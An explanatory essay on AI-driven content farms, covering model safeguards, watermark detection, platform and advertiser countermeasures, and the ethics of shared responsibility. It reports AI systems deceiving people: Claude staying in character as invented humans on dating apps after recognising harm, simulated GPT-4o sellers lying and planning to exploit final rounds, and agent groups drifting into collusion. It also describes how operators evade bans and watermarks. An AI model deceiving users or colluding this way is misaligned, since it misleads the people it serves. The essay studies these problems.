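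Curl ended its bug bounties at the end of January 2026. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's explanation that bounties gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". The bad reports had taken up maintainers' time, and honest researchers have now lost the chance of a reward.

AI has also helped curl. According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg says he knows of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that led to fixes. A ban on AI would have excluded those reports along with the fake ones, whereas ending the payments reduces the incentive to send unchecked reports and still lets people report real flaws.

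## Whether safeguards inside AI models help

Curl's maintainers could deal with fake reports only after people sent them. Companies that make AI models can intervene earlier, while a customer is still producing the text. A *model-level safeguard* is a protection built into one AI model or the service around it. Four kinds matter for content farms.

| Safeguard | Information it relies on | Harm it can reduce | Where it stops |
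|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal and honesty training | One conversation | Lies and fake identities that are obvious from the request | Ordinary requests with a hidden purpose |
| Usage policies and account bans | Evidence that a customer broke the rules | Repeated misuse of one company's service | Customers who return or go elsewhere |
| Provenance marks | Which tool made a text or picture | AI output posing as a photograph or human writing | False material with an honest label, and tools that add no mark |
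| Monitoring across requests | A customer's activity over weeks or months | Bulk deception that looks harmless piece by piece | Models running on the customer's own machines |

### What a single request reveals

A request for a lively article about moles could come from a skin clinic or from AutoBait. The harm depends on how many such articles the customer publishes, where, and why, and the request usually doesn't include this information.

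Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that whether a model's output is harmful often depends on context the model doesn't have. For example, a phishing email might ask an employee to open an attachment before a deadline, as many honest emails do. The danger is in the attachment, which the model never receives, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails. Limiting a model to true statements wouldn't prevent harm either. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did.

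OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts in China that used ChatGPT to write comments complaining that data centers were raising household electricity bills. The accounts posted these comments beside links to real news stories. Many Americans sincerely hold that view. The deception was that the operators pretended to be ordinary Americans.

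Making a model more suspicious also makes it refuse more legitimate requests. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 requests for health articles come from content farms, and that a stricter model refuses 90 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest. The model then refuses 18 requests from farms and 49 from everyone else. If a farm and a clinic send identical requests, no rule based on the wording can separate them. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a game-theoretic version of this result: when an AI cannot tell good users from bad ones, any advice that fully helps the good ones also helps the bad.

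Narayanan and Kapoor see some use for refusal training. They make an exception for material that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-made sexual images of children. Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that the right place for a safeguard varies from case to case, and that blanket statements for or against putting it in the model don't help.

Some of the content farms' tricks support Cullen's view. A novelist might ask a model to invent a former NASA engineer, but asking it to put her byline on a news article as well reveals the deception. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes refusals of this kind. Claude would not name real people as militants for a pro-Russian operation in the Central African Republic, and it resisted working on a fabricated dossier about a Malaysian opposition politician. Both operators carried on with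 less blatant material, so the refusals limited how bad the output was but did not stop the campaigns.

Honesty training can also help when an operator doesn't care about accuracy. AutoBait's prompt required dozens of different slides but didn't require them to be true. A model that listed the real warning signs and then indicated that it had no more would produce a less harmful slideshow, without anyone having to identify the customer first. An improvement to one popular model would reach every farm that uses it. But if invented slides earn more, selection will favor operators who switch to a model that supplies them.

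Experiments differ widely on how honest models are when they have something to sell. In *Moloch's Bargain*, models writing sales pitches had a product description to follow and rarely made false claims, although training raised the rate despite instructions to be truthful. False claims were common in the Bidding Arena, where models bidding for contracts had weaknesses to hide. Neither experiment directly tested whether a model will refuse to write a deceptive advertisement.

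Real cases suggest that a model often won't refuse a harmful request that looks routine. Anthropic found a Kenyan marketer using Claude to turn a promotion for retail brands into batches of tweets that looked like spontaneous posts by the public. In another case, an app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people and talked to at least 25,000 real people in two weeks. The studio's instructions looked like ordinary role-play, and no single conversation showed that the apps were advertising these characters as human. Missing context explains most of the failure to refuse, but in a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude recognized the harm in its reasoning and still stayed in character.

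### Marking what a model produces

A *provenance mark* records that a particular tool made something. For a picture, the mark can be signed data attached to the file or a faint pattern in the image itself. For text, one well-known method uses a secret key to split the vocabulary into two halves before each word, and makes the model slightly favor one of them. A reader notices nothing, but anyone with the key can count how many words came from the favored half. If k of n words did, the score is

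z = (k − n/2) / (√n / 2)

In unmarked text, about half the words fall in the favored half by chance. A 200-word article with 130 words from the favored half scores 4.2, and unmarked text would score that high less than once in 50,000 tries. A 20-word comment with the same proportion, 13 words, is very weak evidence, because about 13 percent of unmarked comments of that length would have at least as many. The method works better on articles than on the short comments that influence campaigns often request.

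Marks that identify AI-generated images could help against AutoBait's fake amateur photographs. If the site or browser displayed the label, readers could see that an image model had made the picture of the mole and would have no reason to treat it as evidence.

A mark on text is less helpful, because it identifies the tool but doesn't show whether the article is true. Labeling every page that contains AI text would not distinguish a content farm from a dog walker who used a chatbot to tidy up a page. A missing mark is also weak evidence that no AI was used. Heavy editing weakens the pattern in a text, some tools never add one, and Anthropic reports that some influence operators removed identifying data from their files.

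### Watching the whole account

Narayanan and Kapoor think it is far easier to identify misuse afterwards than to build safety into a model. An investigator can look at hundreds of requests from one account and at what the customer later published. The risk of losing the account may also deter some people.

Many weak clues can together provide strong evidence. Suppose one customer in 1,000 runs a content farm, and each request from a farm contains some feature that is 1.1 times as common in farms' requests as in other customers' requests. One such request raises the odds that the customer runs a farm by 10 percent. After 100 of them, the odds have grown by a factor of 1.1^100, or about 13,800, and the probability is 93 percent. This assumes that each request is independent evidence. Requests from one account usually resemble one another, so the real gain is smaller, although hundreds of near-identical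 requests are also a clue.

Anthropic's report describes a network of about 70 fake news sites that looked like independent local newsrooms, with invented journalists and matching accounts on X. Anthropic traced them all to one Claude account and to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The network had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, partly to raise the sites' standing with search engines. Its politics apparently depended on who was paying, and it sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite slants for different audiences. Someone who read only one of the sites would have been unlikely to notice either practice.

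Monitoring was slow to catch the network. Its operators registered the web addresses in mid-2025, and the report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted from December 2025 onward, so the sites had months to publish. Anthropic still describes the disruption as early because the articles had attracted little visible engagement.

Volume alone doesn't prove deception, since an honest retailer might generate 10,000 product descriptions with one template. Investigators have to find out what happened to the text, but Anthropic says it loses sight of an influence operation once the operation goes live. After that, it relies on public research and other companies. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to the Kenyan marketer. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that a lead from Meta helped OpenAI find an account whose articles appeared on African news sites under the name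 of a political scientist who doesn't appear to exist.

Readers can learn little from these reports about how the companies treat ordinary content farms. Anthropic's covers seven kinds of misuse, including influence operations, fraud and weapons development, but not publishing for advertising money. The case studies in OpenAI's February report likewise concern scams, covert influence and the targeting of individuals. Investigators may give much less attention to a site full of dubious recipes than to a fake newsroom, even if the two use similar methods.

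### What followed the bans

Some operators came back after being banned. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that the company had exposed in October 2024. The same accounts wrote political articles and advertisements for businesses, which suggested that a marketing firm was behind them. By 2025 the operation was again writing for the same supposed African and British news outlets. It was also using other companies' AI tools and generating far fewer images with OpenAI's models. The ban and the publicity seem to have changed the operation's methods but not ended it.

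The revived operation had a small audience. Its main X account had 172 followers, and 50 videos on one YouTube channel had about 255,000 views in total. That is a poor result for a propaganda campaign, but it could be a fair return for an ad-funded farm if the videos cost almost nothing to make. At an assumed $1 per thousand views, they would earn about $255.

A refusal, like a ban, can fail to stop a campaign. OpenAI reports that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help. The wider effort ran Chinese open-weight models on its own machines, though that does not establish whether this campaign used them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*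 (2025) had already noted that the people the company banned were increasingly combining several models.

Most of the operations in these reports reached few people, but that is weak evidence that the safeguards work, because many had struggled to find an audience before anyone banned them. In one of OpenAI's cases, an account that supplied content to the Russian network Rybar generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and investigators found six of them on different X accounts. The most popular had over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the least popular had 57 views on an account with 827. Since the same model and prompt produced every tweet, the difference probably came from distribution, which the AI company does not control.

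The Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 relied even less on OpenAI's models. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to create campaign material. OpenAI still rated the operation's impact at 5 on a six-point scale, the highest of any operation it had disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

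### When switching tools is cheap

Content farms should respond to costs more readily than governments do, because they exist to make money. Suppose an article earns 50 cents and costs 1 cent to make. If the AI model refuses to write it, the farm can switch to a tool that costs 10 cents per article. Its profit falls from 49 cents to 40, so it keeps publishing. Only producers whose profit per article was less than the added 9 cents would quit.

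The next table applies those two prices to the invented pattern of topics used earlier for AutoBait, with a row for even more obscure topics. Income is again $5 per thousand visits.

| Number of topics | Visits to each article | Profit per article at 1 cent | Profit per article at 10 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50,000 | $249.99 | $249.90 |
| 100 | 5,000 | $24.99 | $24.90 |
| 1,000 | 500 | $2.49 | $2.40 |
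| 10,000 | 50 | $0.24 | $0.15 |
| 100,000 | 5 | $0.015 | −$0.075 |

At 10 cents an article, only the last row stops being profitable, but that row contains 90 percent of the pages and 20 percent of the visits. A modest rise in costs can therefore remove most of the farm's pages while the farm keeps most of its readers. This helps if the main problem is the volume of material that search engines must sort through, but it does much less for people who read the popular pages.

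Bans also add to the cost of each article, and faster bans add more. If replacing an account costs $20 and the old one produced N articles before the ban, the added cost is $20/N per article. To wipe out a profit of 49 cents per article, the company would have to ban each account within 40 articles. Spread over the 8,913 articles that LKM's network published, the $20 would add about a fifth of a cent to each.

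In another of Anthropic's cases, one person in rural Bangladesh used 29 accounts to produce at least 300 false political stories, or about ten per account. If each account cost $20, that would be nearly $2 a story, enough to make many ad-funded content farms unprofitable. But this operator was promoting a political party and may have paid far less for the accounts. Anthropic banned the accounts and built tools to detect the operation's patterns of behavior, because it expected the person to try again.

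Both calculations depend on the price of the alternative. If the second tool costs 2 cents instead of 10, every row of the table stays profitable. Open-weight models make cheap alternatives more likely. Anyone who downloads one can run it without an account, and its developer cannot monitor their requests or withdraw the copy. Großmann cites research showing that people can remove the safety training from such models relatively easily.

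A content farm doesn't need the most capable model. The Llama model whose sales pitches people preferred in *Moloch's Bargain* is open-weight and small enough to run on a good gaming computer.

Switching tools still takes effort. Many beginners buy their prompts and methods from teachers, and may give up if a tool stops working or requires technical skill. Even organized groups don't always choose the obvious alternative. For reasons OpenAI could not determine, the Chinese operators who wrote about electricity bills used ChatGPT even though OpenAI blocks access from China and capable Chinese models were available.

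Many people who use open-weight models rent them from a hosting company, which can monitor its customers. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest requiring every host, whether its models are open or closed, to meet standards for detecting and reporting misuse. This would cover more of the market than safeguards at a few leading AI companies, but not people who run models on their own machines.

### When every part behaves well

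Better safeguards in every model would not prevent the harms that come from many acceptable actions taken at once. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) points out that a system can behave badly even when each of its components behaves well. *Institutional AI* applies this to AI agents that pass every test alone but drift into collusion when they interact, which an audit of one agent would miss. Großmann writes that alignment "does not compose", meaning that showing each system does what people intend does not guarantee that the group will.

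Großmann reviews several experiments from 2026. In one, Shen and colleagues built organizations of AI agents from models trained to follow the written principles that Anthropic uses for Claude. The organizations achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. In another, De Marzo and colleagues found that pressure to conform could push a population of agents toward the opposite of the opinion they started with. Großmann acknowledges that none of the studies established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand, so some of the harm may have come from existing flaws that became visible only in a group.

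The agents in these experiments also influenced one another directly, whereas the models that write for rival content farms usually have no contact. The farms affect one another by competing for the same limited things, such as places in search results and reviewers' time. Job applications are a closer comparison than these experiments. No refusal rule would stop tailored letters from losing their value as a signal, because no individual letter is objectionable.

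Training a model can reduce the harm from false claims, because each article that contains one is harmful on its own. If a popular model stopped inventing doctors, fewer invented doctors would appear on the web, though operators could still make some with another tool. Training cannot do the same for 100,000 accurate articles about unblocking a sink, because the model receives the requests one at a time and each answer may be good.

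## What platforms and advertisers can change

A search engine that indexes 100,000 similar articles can count them, but an AI model answering one request at a time can't. Search engines, social platforms and advertisers can also use *ecosystem-level measures*, which change the rankings, payments, entry costs or rules that many actors face. An operator can't avoid these measures just by switching to another AI model.

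### Ranking

Ranking an article lower reduces its visits and so the operator's income. At the $5 per thousand visits assumed earlier, an article that would normally get 500 visits earns $2.50. Losing a fifth of those visits would make an AutoBait article, which costs $2.24, unprofitable, while an article that costs five cents could lose 98 percent and still break even. Making very cheap articles unprofitable therefore requires demoting them almost to the point of removal.

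In March 2024, Google introduced a policy against *scaled content abuse*, which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings rather than help people. The policy applies whether the pages were written by people, software or both, so Google doesn't have to prove that a site used AI. Companion policies cover reusing expired web addresses and publishing outsiders' material on a trusted site to exploit its ranking.

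Google expected these policies and a ranking update to reduce low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 40 percent. In April it put the reduction at 45 percent but did not publish the data, so outsiders cannot check the figure. The *Data Voids* comparison of search results found little change in quality, but it is not a fair test because it ended in March, before Google had finished the update.

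Later cases suggest enforcement has been inconsistent. Brown Brothers Media was still prominent in Google News long after the policy took effect, and Google appeared to act only after reporters had investigated. Publishers also adapt. Bevendorff and colleagues had already seen affiliate links gradually return between Google's updates, and a site that loses its Google ranking may still get readers through Bing.

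### Payment

A platform can also leave material online but stop paying for it. In July 2025, YouTube clarified that mass-produced and repetitive videos cannot earn a share of advertising income. The same month, Meta announced that Facebook accounts repeatedly reposting other people's work would lose their payments for a time and reach fewer people. Meta's rule does little about newly generated AI pictures, because they aren't copies of anyone's posts.

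Meta said it had acted against about 500,000 accounts for spam or fake engagement in the first half of 2025. That figure measures Meta's effort, but it doesn't show how many similar accounts remained. Caleb Chan's network is a rough test of YouTube's rule. The network got its 45 million views after the rule took effect, and YouTube terminated the 20 channels only after press coverage.

Advertisers can withdraw their money without waiting for a platform to act. A company can keep an *exclusion list* of sites where it refuses to advertise, or an *inclusion list* of the only sites where it will. A content farm can get around an exclusion list by moving to a new web address, which works until someone classifies that address too. An inclusion list blocks the new address from the start, but it also blocks an honest new magazine. Many large advertisers now buy through private marketplaces, which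 are invitation-only auctions that accounted for nearly 88 percent of programmatic spending in the second quarter of 2025, according to the Association of National Advertisers (ANA, 2025).

The association's estimate that 15 percent of spending went to made-for-advertising sites dates from 2023. Its *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* for the first quarter of 2026 puts the figure at 0.4 to 0.6 percent during 2025. HispanicAd's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2025) reports that the share of budgets paying for effective ads on sites that met advertisers' quality requirements rose from 36 percent in 2023 to 41 percent in early 2025. That is close to the roughly 42 percent expected if advertisers had moved the money to other sites and it had worked as well there as the rest of their spending.

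This is the best evidence that cutting off payment can work, but it comes from advertisers who take part in the benchmark and probably watch their spending more closely than most. Even among these advertisers, the better performers turned 54 percent of their spending into ads that met ANA's standards, compared with 32 percent for the others (ANA, 2026).

The share of spending going to made-for-advertising sites then rose to 1.1 percent in early 2026, and the association named AI slop as a growing part of the problem. Even a small share can pay for a lot of cheap text. At 1.1 percent, these sites receive $1.1 million of every $100 million spent. If half of that reached the site owners, it would cover about 245,000 articles at AutoBait's cost.

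### Deezer's AI music

Deezer, a French music streaming service, has changed both how it recommends tracks and how it pays for them. Since 2025 it has run a detector on new tracks, labeled the fully AI-generated ones, and kept them out of automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists. It also refuses to pay royalties on fake streams. Streaming services commonly divide a pool of money according to each track's share of plays, so a fraudster can take money from musicians by having bots play a track over and over. AI makes this harder to spot because a fraudster can generate 10,000 tracks and spread a million fake plays across them, which comes to only 100 plays each.

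*AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that Deezer now receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new music on peak days. These tracks account for only 1 to 3 percent of streams, and up to 85 percent of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. If that fraud rate still holds, genuine listening to AI tracks could be as little as 0.15 to 0.45 percent of all streams.

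Much of the gap between uploads and listening would probably exist without Deezer's rules, so it is weak evidence that they work. The upload figure covers one day's new tracks, while the streaming figure covers the whole catalog, including decades of hits. Most new songs by unknown human musicians also get few plays.

Apple Music provides a rough comparison. AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music but nobody is actually listening* reports that more than a third of the tracks Apple Music receives are fully AI-generated, yet they make up less than 0.5 percent of usage. Music In Africa's *Apple Music outlines AI measures in industry letter* says that Apple collects AI labels from music suppliers but does not show them to listeners. AI listening can therefore stay low without visible labels. The comparison is weaker evidence about recommendations, because Apple relies heavily on human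 editors, who may pass over AI tracks anyway. The two companies may also count fake streams differently.

Other evidence suggests that AI music does reach people elsewhere. Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that nearly 57 percent of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. But a single track is weak evidence, and Deezer gives no matching figure for its long-standing users. A better test would leave AI tracks in the recommendations of some randomly chosen listeners and compare what they played with what other listeners played. Deezer's planned switch for hiding AI music won't provide that test, because the people who use it will be those who already dislike AI music.

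Deezer's measures have not discouraged uploads. The service received about 10,000 AI tracks a day in January 2025 and 60,000 a year later, according to Music Business Worldwide's *AI music invasion doubles on Deezer* and *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily*, respectively. An uploader usually sends a track to many services at once through a distributor. If Deezer provides 2 percent of the uploader's expected income, cutting off its payments leaves the other 98 percent.

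Apple also fines accounts linked to fake streams. Music In Africa's *Apple Music flags 2 billion fraudulent streams amid AI audio surge* reports that Apple doubled these fines in February 2026, from 5–25 percent of the royalties at stake to 10–50 percent. If a service only withholds royalties, fraud with no other costs is profitable whenever any fake streams escape detection. Suppose a fraudster earns $100 from each batch of streams that escapes detection and pays a $50 fine for each batch that doesn't. The fraud loses money once Apple catches more than two-thirds of the batches. With a $10 fine, Apple would have to catch about 91 percent. Apple credits its penalty with a 60 percent fall in fraud, though better detection could explain some of that.

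### Paying for what AI leaves out

Instead of penalizing AI content, a platform could pay extra for whatever is in short supply. Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, models a platform whose creators can make something by hand at a cost or have an AI model make it for nothing. The AI produces too much of some styles and too little of others, because no model matches the spread of people's tastes perfectly. Each item's creator earns

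income = (1 − γ) × (demand ÷ supply)^α

Here γ is the platform's share of the revenue, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly scarcity raises income. Scarce styles earn more per item, so the platform can find them without an AI detector. It pays a fixed bonus for each item whose income reaches a threshold.

In one of the paper's examples, half of the audience wants common styles and half wants rare ones, but 90 percent of the AI's output is in common styles. The platform keeps 85 percent of revenue, α is 0.5, and making an item by hand costs 0.15. Solving the equations gives these results:

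| | No bonus | Most profitable bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Creators working by hand | 5% | 20% |
| Share of content in rare styles | 14% | 28% |
| Platform's profit per consumer | 0.783 | 0.802 |

The bonus doubles the supply of rare styles and brings in more money than it costs, but half of the audience still gets only 28 percent of the content. Chaimanowong proves that no bonus of this kind can restore the original mix. If supply matched demand, every item would earn the same, so either every creator or none would qualify for the bonus. Creators would then save money by switching to AI, and common styles would dominate again.

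The platform's interests also differ from the audience's. If the AI made 20 percent of its output in rare styles instead of 10, the platform would profit most by paying no bonus and letting everyone use AI. But in a longer simulation, where each new AI model learned from the platform's existing content, the model drifted toward material few people wanted, and the best bonus tested raised total profit over ten periods by about 8 percent.

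The model uses income as a sign of value, which is risky when people can raise their income with tricks. A song with enough fake streams would qualify for the bonus, and AutoBait's slideshow might too. Chaimanowong also assumes that creators cannot aim the AI at scarce styles, but an operator with a good traffic dashboard might be able to.

### The cost of entry

Since 2023, Amazon has limited self-publishing authors to three new e-books a day. Few honest authors would notice the limit, but one account can still publish more than 1,000 books a year, and an operator with ten accounts can publish ten times as many. Such a limit depends on making extra accounts hard to open.

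Identity checks can do that, but they exclude people without the right documents and deter writers with good reasons to stay anonymous. Operators can hire real people to pass the checks or buy accounts that have already passed them. Strict entry rules may therefore make established accounts and websites more valuable to buyers such as Brown Brothers Media.

A refundable deposit targets spam more directly. Suppose a platform holds $1 for each upload and keeps the money if it judges the item to be spam. If it catches 60 percent of spam and wrongly penalizes 1 percent of honest work, the expected cost per upload is 60 cents for a spammer and one cent for anyone else. The spammer's cost would exceed a profit of 49 cents per article. But a newcomer with 100 songs would have to put up $100 before earning anything, which could be harder for a teenager in Lagos than for the owner of a profitable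 spam operation.

Minimum payment thresholds also hurt beginners. Since 2024, Spotify has paid nothing for recordings with fewer than 1,000 streams in the previous year. This removes the income from a huge catalog of barely played tracks, including those by real musicians just starting out. Making tricks harder without changing anything else can even lower quality, as it does in the clickbait model of Immorlica and colleagues.

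### Reputation

A deposit can back either a whole account or a specific claim. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested a deposit on specific claims, called a *warrant*, in a simulated shop where GPT-4o played both sellers and buyers. A seller who attaches a warrant stakes money on the product being as advertised. A buyer who finds that it isn't can pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the stake.

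A seller earns $4 by selling a good product honestly and $6 by selling a poor one as good. Sellers stake $8 on each product they advertise as good and forfeit it if a buyer successfully challenges the claim, so a seller caught lying loses $2. If buyers successfully challenge a fraction k of false claims, lying earns an average of 6 − 8k dollars, which is less than the $4 from an honest sale when k is above 1/4.

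Adding warrants to customer ratings cut the average number of deceptive sales per run from about 46 to 14. Sellers' profits rose by about a third, and buyers' gains nearly doubled. The researchers then sent sellers messages describing one of three financial pressures: higher platform fees, debts, or a price war. With warrants, deceptive sales averaged zero after the messages about fees and one after those about debts. After the price-war messages they averaged 8.0, only slightly below the 9.8 with ratings alone.

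Lei and colleagues suggest that a price war squeezes honest sellers' profits. But the platform set all the prices in the simulation, so the messages seem to have changed how sellers behaved without changing what they could earn. Each condition had only five runs, and the results varied a lot. With ratings alone, sellers under pressure made surprisingly few deceptive sales, 7 to 10, perhaps because they could exchange messages in those runs. This makes the near-zero results a smaller improvement than the drop from 46 suggests.

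Warrants address a weakness of ratings. When the researchers questioned sellers in the ratings-only market, all planned to exploit the final rounds, when a bad rating would no longer matter, and 63 percent showed an intention to return under a new identity. A seller who has staked $8 can lose it even in the final rounds or after changing identity. But the buyer must be able to show that the claim was false and care enough to try, and someone who has read a free article about moles has little reason to.

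Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, studied a platform that never learns which claims are true and sees only complaints. It lowers a seller's reputation by

penalty = c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

D is the complaint rate, r is the seller's reputation from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall severity. The threshold τ protects honest sellers from mistaken complaints. In the simulation, the rate of mistaken complaints was about 5 percent, and the platform ignored any complaint rate below 7.5 percent. λ makes each complaint above the threshold count for more as reputation rises, up to 4.6 times as much for sellers with the highest reputation, because buyers are less likely to question a trusted seller.

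Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 89 to 96 percent under the other penalties tested. Dishonest sellers lost customers as their ratings fell, which protected buyers. Yet the penalty alone barely changed how often the AI sellers invented product features. They became much more honest only when the researchers also added a note to a seller's prompt after its rating fell, telling it to reconsider its behavior.

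A platform cannot write independent sellers' prompts, but it might not need to. In Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic market, bankruptcies alone changed the population of agents, although no agent knew the rules. Yang and colleagues ran their market for only five or six rounds, so such an effect had little time to appear.

Their simulation also treats mistaken complaints as random, but a real competitor could pay people to complain. A seller with a ruined reputation can also open a new account. If new accounts start with a good reputation, the penalty is easy to escape, but if they start with a poor one, honest newcomers struggle to make their first sales.

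### Mistakes and lost income

Deezer says it filters out 99.9 percent of AI music, according to RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026). That figure doesn't measure how often the detector flags human-made songs by mistake. If Deezer receives about 90,000 human-made tracks a day, a detector that wrongly flags 0.1 percent of them would mislabel 90 a day, or about 33,000 a year. At 1 percent, it would mislabel about 330,000 a year. The detector can also miss AI songs, and Michigan Public (2025) reports that Deezer's researchers acknowledged that people could bypass it.

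Wrongly labeling a track as AI-generated does less damage than wrongly deleting it, so a platform should require stronger evidence for deletion. In July 2026, Deezer announced that it would remove AI tracks that people had promoted with fake plays or that nobody had heard for six months, according to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*. Requiring a second sign in addition to the detector's result protects most musicians whose work the detector mislabels, but a rival could still get their songs deleted by buying fake plays for them.

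Deezer also has commercial reasons to act. In its survey with the polling company Ipsos, 80 percent of people wanted labels on AI music, and Deezer licenses its detector to other companies. Its subscribers pay the same fee whether or not they listen to AI tracks, whereas a platform funded by advertising has more to lose because it earns money from every view. Chaimanowong puts the typical commission of platforms such as YouTube at 30 to 45 percent. If Chan's network earned between $10,000 and $100,000 a month and YouTube's commission was 45 percent, YouTube kept roughly $8,000 to $82,000 of monthly revenue. Removing the channels would cost it less than that, since many viewers would watch something else.

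Advertising fraud can involve much larger sums. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Meta had projected in internal documents that about 10 percent of its 2024 revenue would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and too broad. According to the same report, Meta banned advertisers only when its systems calculated at least a 95 percent chance of fraud, and charged higher prices to those it only suspected. A high threshold protects honest advertisers from mistaken bans, but it also let Meta keep earning money from advertisers it thought were probably dishonest.

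## Who is responsible, in ethics and in law

When Meta charged higher prices to advertisers it suspected of fraud, one company had the evidence and made the choice. Blame is harder to assign for an article like AutoBait's slideshow about moles, because many people help produce or pay for it and most of them never read it.

| Who | What they could know | What they gain | What they could prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
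| Publisher | That the expert is invented and nobody checked the article | Ad or referral income | Its own false articles |
| Tool seller | What customers want the prompts or software for | Sales, even if customers lose money | Ready-made deception |
| Model developer | Customers' requests, but rarely what they publish | Usage fees | Obvious lies and repeated misuse of its own service |
| Platform | How many similar pages exist and how they perform | Ad income and more material to show | Visits and payments to thousands of farms |
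| Ad exchange | The site's address and sales history | A share of each sale | Ad sales on farms it can identify |
| Advertiser | Where its ads ran, if it asks | Cheap ads | Its own spending on farms |
| Reader | The headline, then the page | A free article | Very little |

The publisher knows most about the deception but can close only its own content farm. A search engine may never notice that a farm's expert is invented, yet one change to its ranking affects every farm that depends on it. Some of the ignorance is also convenient, because an advertiser that asked for a full list of the sites showing its ads might have to give up some of its cheapest ads.

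### The problem of many hands

When many public officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the "problem of many hands" in a 1980 article. He rejected two common answers. Blaming whoever is in charge excuses subordinates who knew better, and blaming the whole organization means that nobody in particular has to answer for what happened.

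He preferred to judge each person separately by asking whether they contributed to the result and whether they acted from ignorance or under compulsion. Someone can be responsible without being the only cause, so "somebody else would have done it" is a poor excuse. By this standard, AutoBait's operators are clearly responsible, and so is a manager at an ad exchange who recognizes a farm and keeps selling its ad space. An actor who reads a script for an unknown client has a better excuse, at least until the script becomes obviously false.

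Officials share an employer that can investigate them and change its procedures. Rival content farms have no common superior, which is why their case resembles Critch and Russell's "Type 1" risks. If each farm contributes only a tiny part of the harm, judging owners one at a time may also leave most of it unexplained.

### Whether one farm makes a difference

The owner of a content farm might object that closing one site among thousands would leave readers no better off. The philosopher Shelly Kagan answered a similar objection in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011). One shopper who buys a chicken probably has no effect on how many chickens farmers raise, because butchers order in bulk. But suppose a butcher orders 25 more chickens after every 25 sold. A shopper who can't tell which purchase will trigger the order has a 1-in-25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer, so the expected harm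 is the suffering of one chicken.

The same reasoning applies to content farms if their harm comes in steps. Suppose that each time another 1,000 farms open, an honest publisher gives up and readers lose 1,000 units of welfare. One farm in 1,000 triggers a loss, so

expected harm per farm = 1/1,000 × 1,000 units = 1 unit

The philosopher Mark Budolfson replied that real supply chains may not respond this way because they contain slack. A shop that sells one fewer chicken may throw one more away, so the chance of affecting an order can be far below 1 in 25.

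Kagan's calculation also requires the owner to have no idea how close the next threshold is. Suppose the owner's best estimate is about 500 other farms, and the uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50. The chance of opening the thousandth farm is practically zero, and so is the expected harm. If the best estimate is about 1,000 other farms, with the same uncertainty, the chance is about 0.8 percent and the expected harm is 8 units. The average harm per farm can therefore differ greatly from the harm one owner should expect to cause. Steven McMullen and Matthew Halteman have defended Kagan's conclusion for meat, arguing that individual shoppers probably do affect production, but that conclusion may not hold for other markets.

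Another philosopher, Julia Nefsky, argued that some collective harms may have no trigger at all. Derek Parfit had imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that increases a victim's pain by too little to notice. Kagan thought that if the victim ends up in agony, some press must have made a noticeable difference. Nefsky answered that this doesn't follow, just as grains of sand can add up to a heap without any single grain turning them into one. Readers' trust in search results may decline in the same way, without any one farm causing a noticeable loss. Nefsky later argued that a person can help bring about an outcome without making the difference to whether it happens.

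Much of the harm from content farms doesn't raise this puzzle. Someone who ignores a dangerous mole because of an invented slide in an article has been harmed by that article. Each fake security report took time from curl's maintainers, whether or not it was the one that persuaded them to end the bounties.

Replacement is a bigger problem for Kagan's argument. Suppose a farm gets 100,000 visits. If it closed, 80,000 would go to equally bad farms and 20,000 to honest pages, so closing it would improve only 20,000 visits. If every farm is in the same position, the harm each could prevent by closing alone adds up to only a fifth of the harm they do together. Each owner can truthfully claim to make little difference, even though readers would be much better off if all the farms closed.

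### A shared duty to change the system

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed an account of responsibility for this kind of situation, most fully in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). She wrote about sweatshop clothing, where shoppers, brands and factory owners can all follow accepted rules and still sustain an unjust system. Courts usually look for someone who caused a past harm, which separates the guilty from everyone else. Young thought that people who take part in an unjust structure also share a duty to change it, even if they are not to blame, and that they can fulfill this duty only by acting with others.

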